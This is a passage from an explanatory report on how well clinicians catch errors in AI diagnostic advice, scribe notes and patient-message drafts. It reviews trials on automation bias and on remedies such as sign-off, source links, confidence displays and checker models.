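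About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The first group also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap in diagnostic reasoning on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

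The trial's comparison group received correct advice, although KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk, describes the group as unassisted. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial can't show whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

A Spanish simulation gives a better idea of what doctors would have done without the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors interview simulated patients in 260 spoken consultations. An AI assistant followed every conversation but displayed its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see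 it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

Much of the apparent copying may therefore come from the doctor and the model independently making the same mistake. The remaining 17 points could be due to overreliance or chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). The same caution applies to routine care, including the Kenyan clinics where officers adopted 58% of potentially harmful recommendations.

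### Gains from AI assistance

The same assistant also helped the Spanish doctors, who could list up to three diagnoses per consultation. They included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, but consultations with it took 10.7% longer. The doctors without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, so the gain was larger than it would be in a normal clinic. The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the product.

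Trials that let the comparison group use ordinary references have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 American physicians. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. The physicians with access to it must have missed much of what it could offer, which is the opposite of accepting wrong advice.

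In a later trial, 92 physicians worked through five complicated cases that involved decisions about tests and treatment. NEJM Journal Watch reports that those with GPT-4 did significantly better, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they also took longer. The largest gain comes from another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, with 60 participants. KAUST puts the gain at 27.5 percentage points and credits the physicians' LLM training, but all 60 had that training, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of the LLM.

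*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some reassuring evidence from real consultations. Researchers tried to distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who hadn't, and did little better than chance. If the physicians had copied the assessments wholesale, the researchers would probably have been able to tell the notes apart. The comparison can't show whether the physicians would have rejected a wrong assessment, because it looked for general differences between notes, not for errors.

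### Finding errors in notes, messages and answers

Reviewing a draft differs from making a diagnosis because the clinician has to find an error before deciding what to do about it.

*For the record*, a review of scribe technology, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and these are probably easier to spot than an LLM's errors.

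Clinicians do much worse with omissions. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews of AI-written summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026, *CARE*) found that unaided clinicians caught 50.4% of the omissions. In the scribe maker's study, unaided clinicians found errors in far fewer notes than an automated reviewer did, but this result is harder to interpret. Fox and colleagues suggest that unaided review may miss a lot, but the automated reviewer could also have been too strict.

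Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients mostly measure editing. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 7% of drafts would have been unsafe if sent unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts. In pilots with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and almost always edited the ones they did use. Time savings were inconsistent.

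Dartmouth researchers compared AI-drafted replies with physicians' own across 146,000 conversations (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). Shryock (2026) reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often correct names, doses and test details in notes drafted by AI scribes. Such frequent editing shows that clinicians read the drafts, but it doesn't measure what share of the errors they catch, because a wrong dose that nobody notices is never edited.

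*MEDHALU*, by Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, compared how well people and models recognise hallucinated answers to health questions. Thirty people with a degree in health or medicine and 30 without one judged 500 answers. GPT-3.5 had written most of them after being told to include a plausible hallucination. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising hallucinated answers and recognising clean ones, and is 1 for a perfect judge. The experts scored 0.70, the laypeople 0.57 and GPT-4 0.56.

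About 74% of the answers in the benchmark were hallucinated, so a judge who called every answer hallucinated would have been right about as often as the experts were. Macro-F1 penalises that strategy, so it is a fairer measure than accuracy here. Some of the "hallucinations" were only vague or failed to answer the question, and a clinician might reasonably have accepted them. The models are also old. The comparison between experts and laypeople is less likely to become outdated. The experts had two hours to judge 50 answers and could consult reference works such as UpToDate.

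### Why review misses errors

Time is the most obvious constraint. *For the record* reports a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note in simulations, or an hour and a half a day for 20 notes. The physicians in the 2025 trial in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case and still accepted wrong advice, so extra time is unlikely to solve the whole problem.

Fluent text makes plausible errors hard to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* says fluent language may worsen automation bias, but the studies it found had not tested this directly.

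An omission is even harder to notice because nothing on the page prompts the reader to check for it. The experiments by Jabbour and by Qazi planted wrong diagnoses, so they provide little evidence of how often clinicians would notice a missing guideline condition, such as the kidney threshold.

Trust also builds when a system is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

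The drop is larger than the harm from bad suggestions alone, because good suggestions raised the first figure. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those contributed to the drop either. But such runs of correct output become common as systems improve. If 30% of outputs contain an error, the chance of ten correct outputs in a row is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). If 5% do, it is about 60%. A clinician using the better system will see fewer errors but will usually be less prepared for them.

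### Faulty notes signed in a day

Suppose a clinician signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day and 30% of them contain an error, close to the rate in the audit of three commercial scribes. That makes six faulty notes. Suppose also that the clinician catches and corrects 60% of these. The 60% is an assumption, not a measured rate. The number of faulty notes signed each day is then

20 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = 2.4,

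or 12 in a five-day week. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Share of faulty notes caught | Faulty notes signed per day | Per five-day week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 12 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 3 |

To sign only one faulty note a week, the clinician would have to catch 29 out of 30 faulty notes, or 97%. A note counts as caught only if the clinician finds every error in it, so if the clinician corrects an obvious error but misses a subtle one, a faulty note still goes into the record.

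Halving the scribe's error rate would halve the number of faulty notes signed only if the clinician kept reviewing as carefully as before.

### Mandatory sign-off and source links

Most organisations already use mandatory sign-off as a remedy. In the diagnostic experiments, the clinician always made the final decision, as sign-off requires, but clinicians still accepted some wrong advice. Sign-off establishes who is responsible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. However, sign-off gives the clinician no new information about where the error is.

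Source links do give new information, and the best evidence on them is mixed. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology, from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. The physician answered alone.
2. The physician saw the system's answer with its cited passages, in which software had highlighted the relevant sentences, and rated whether each passage supported the answer.
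3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. On the whole, the citations were a useful guide to whether the system was right. It was correct on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support for its answer and on 65.8% of the others.

The trouble came when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer:

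| Situation | Seemed supported | Did not seem supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The lower row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it, in which case the citation didn't cause the switch. The study had no group without citations to settle the question.

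Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians can mistake a passage about the right disease or drug for proof that the answer is correct. Selective guideline adherence produces this kind of citation. For example, a system might highlight the NICE line that names nitrofurantoin as a first choice but leave out the kidney function threshold that follows.

Links can also lead to real but irrelevant papers. For *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers told models to cite a PubMed ID for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different IDs, of which only 15.3% led to clinically relevant papers. A doctor who checks only that a cited paper exists won't notice if it is irrelevant.

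Better links between AI claims and their sources may not change what people do with the output. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used an interface that matched each claim in an LLM's answer with evidence from the source. They trusted the output less than with ordinary citations but edited it about as much, partly because of time pressure. The participants weren't clinicians, but clinicians also work under considerable time pressure.

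Output without source links also takes longer to check. *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes a senior GP in China who thought an AI assistant had invented an MRI finding. After searching the records, he found similar wording in a neurologist's note. A link would have saved him the search and shown that the phrase did not come from the radiology report. This is one doctor's experience, but it shows how checking can use up the time the assistant saves.

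### Confidence displays

A model's stated confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but other models can rate its answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other LLMs.

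The physicians with the display scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The display is one of the few interface changes with a measured benefit in a randomised trial that used deliberately wrong advice. Because the trial tested both cues together, its results can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light also depends on the three models recognising errors, and errors that researchers plant may be easier to recognise than those a model makes itself. If all three models have learned the same outdated threshold, the light will be green for advice based on it.

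### A second model as checker

Instead of showing only a traffic light, a checker can point to the faulty sentence. Bedi and colleagues had a model flag unsupported sentences in a summary and passages in the source that the summary seemed to have missed. With the flags, the share of omissions that clinicians found themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, without extra review time. The paper also reports 79.0% for clinicians and software combined, which adds the omissions that the software surfaced.

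The flags are much less useful for long records. On one hospital's discharge summaries, the software had to flag 66% of the source sentences, about 236 per patient, to keep missed omissions within the chosen limit. Few clinicians would read that many. The software flagged far fewer sentences as unsupported, 8% to 24% of those in a summary.

A checker that flags only high-confidence omissions will miss most omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that list the facts in a transcript and look for each one in the note. If 3 of a day's 20 notes had an omission, then at the benchmark's rates the method that names each missing fact would flag about 0.7 of those 3 and raise 0.5 false alarms. The cheaper, single-prompt method would flag about 1.1 and raise 1.1 false alarms. Neither method works well when another mention of the omitted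 fact remains elsewhere in the note, and the settings needed recalibrating on real notes from commercial scribes.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the benefit of any second reader depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the clinician. In the signing example, the clinician misses 40% of the faulty notes, or 2.4 a day. If a checker also missed 40%, but independently, 16% would go uncaught, or about one a day. If it missed exactly the same notes as the clinician, 2.4 a day would still go uncaught. The two are most likely to miss the same error when it is an omission.

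### Asking the clinician to decide first

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found less overreliance when people wrote down a decision before seeing the AI's advice, which lets them compare the two instead of starting from the advice. The evidence from medicine is less clear. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. In the dermatology study, the physicians all answered first, but they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

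Other techniques for making people stop and think have also had disappointing results. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which these techniques, known as cognitive forcing, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output suits advice better than documentation. A doctor who had to write the note before seeing the scribe's draft would have no use for the scribe, but a prescriber could enter "eGFR 38, pivmecillinam" in a few seconds before opening the advice. If the advice then recommended nitrofurantoin, the disagreement would be a reason to check the guideline. A prescriber who had forgotten the eGFR threshold for nitrofurantoin would choose it too, and the error would go unnoticed.
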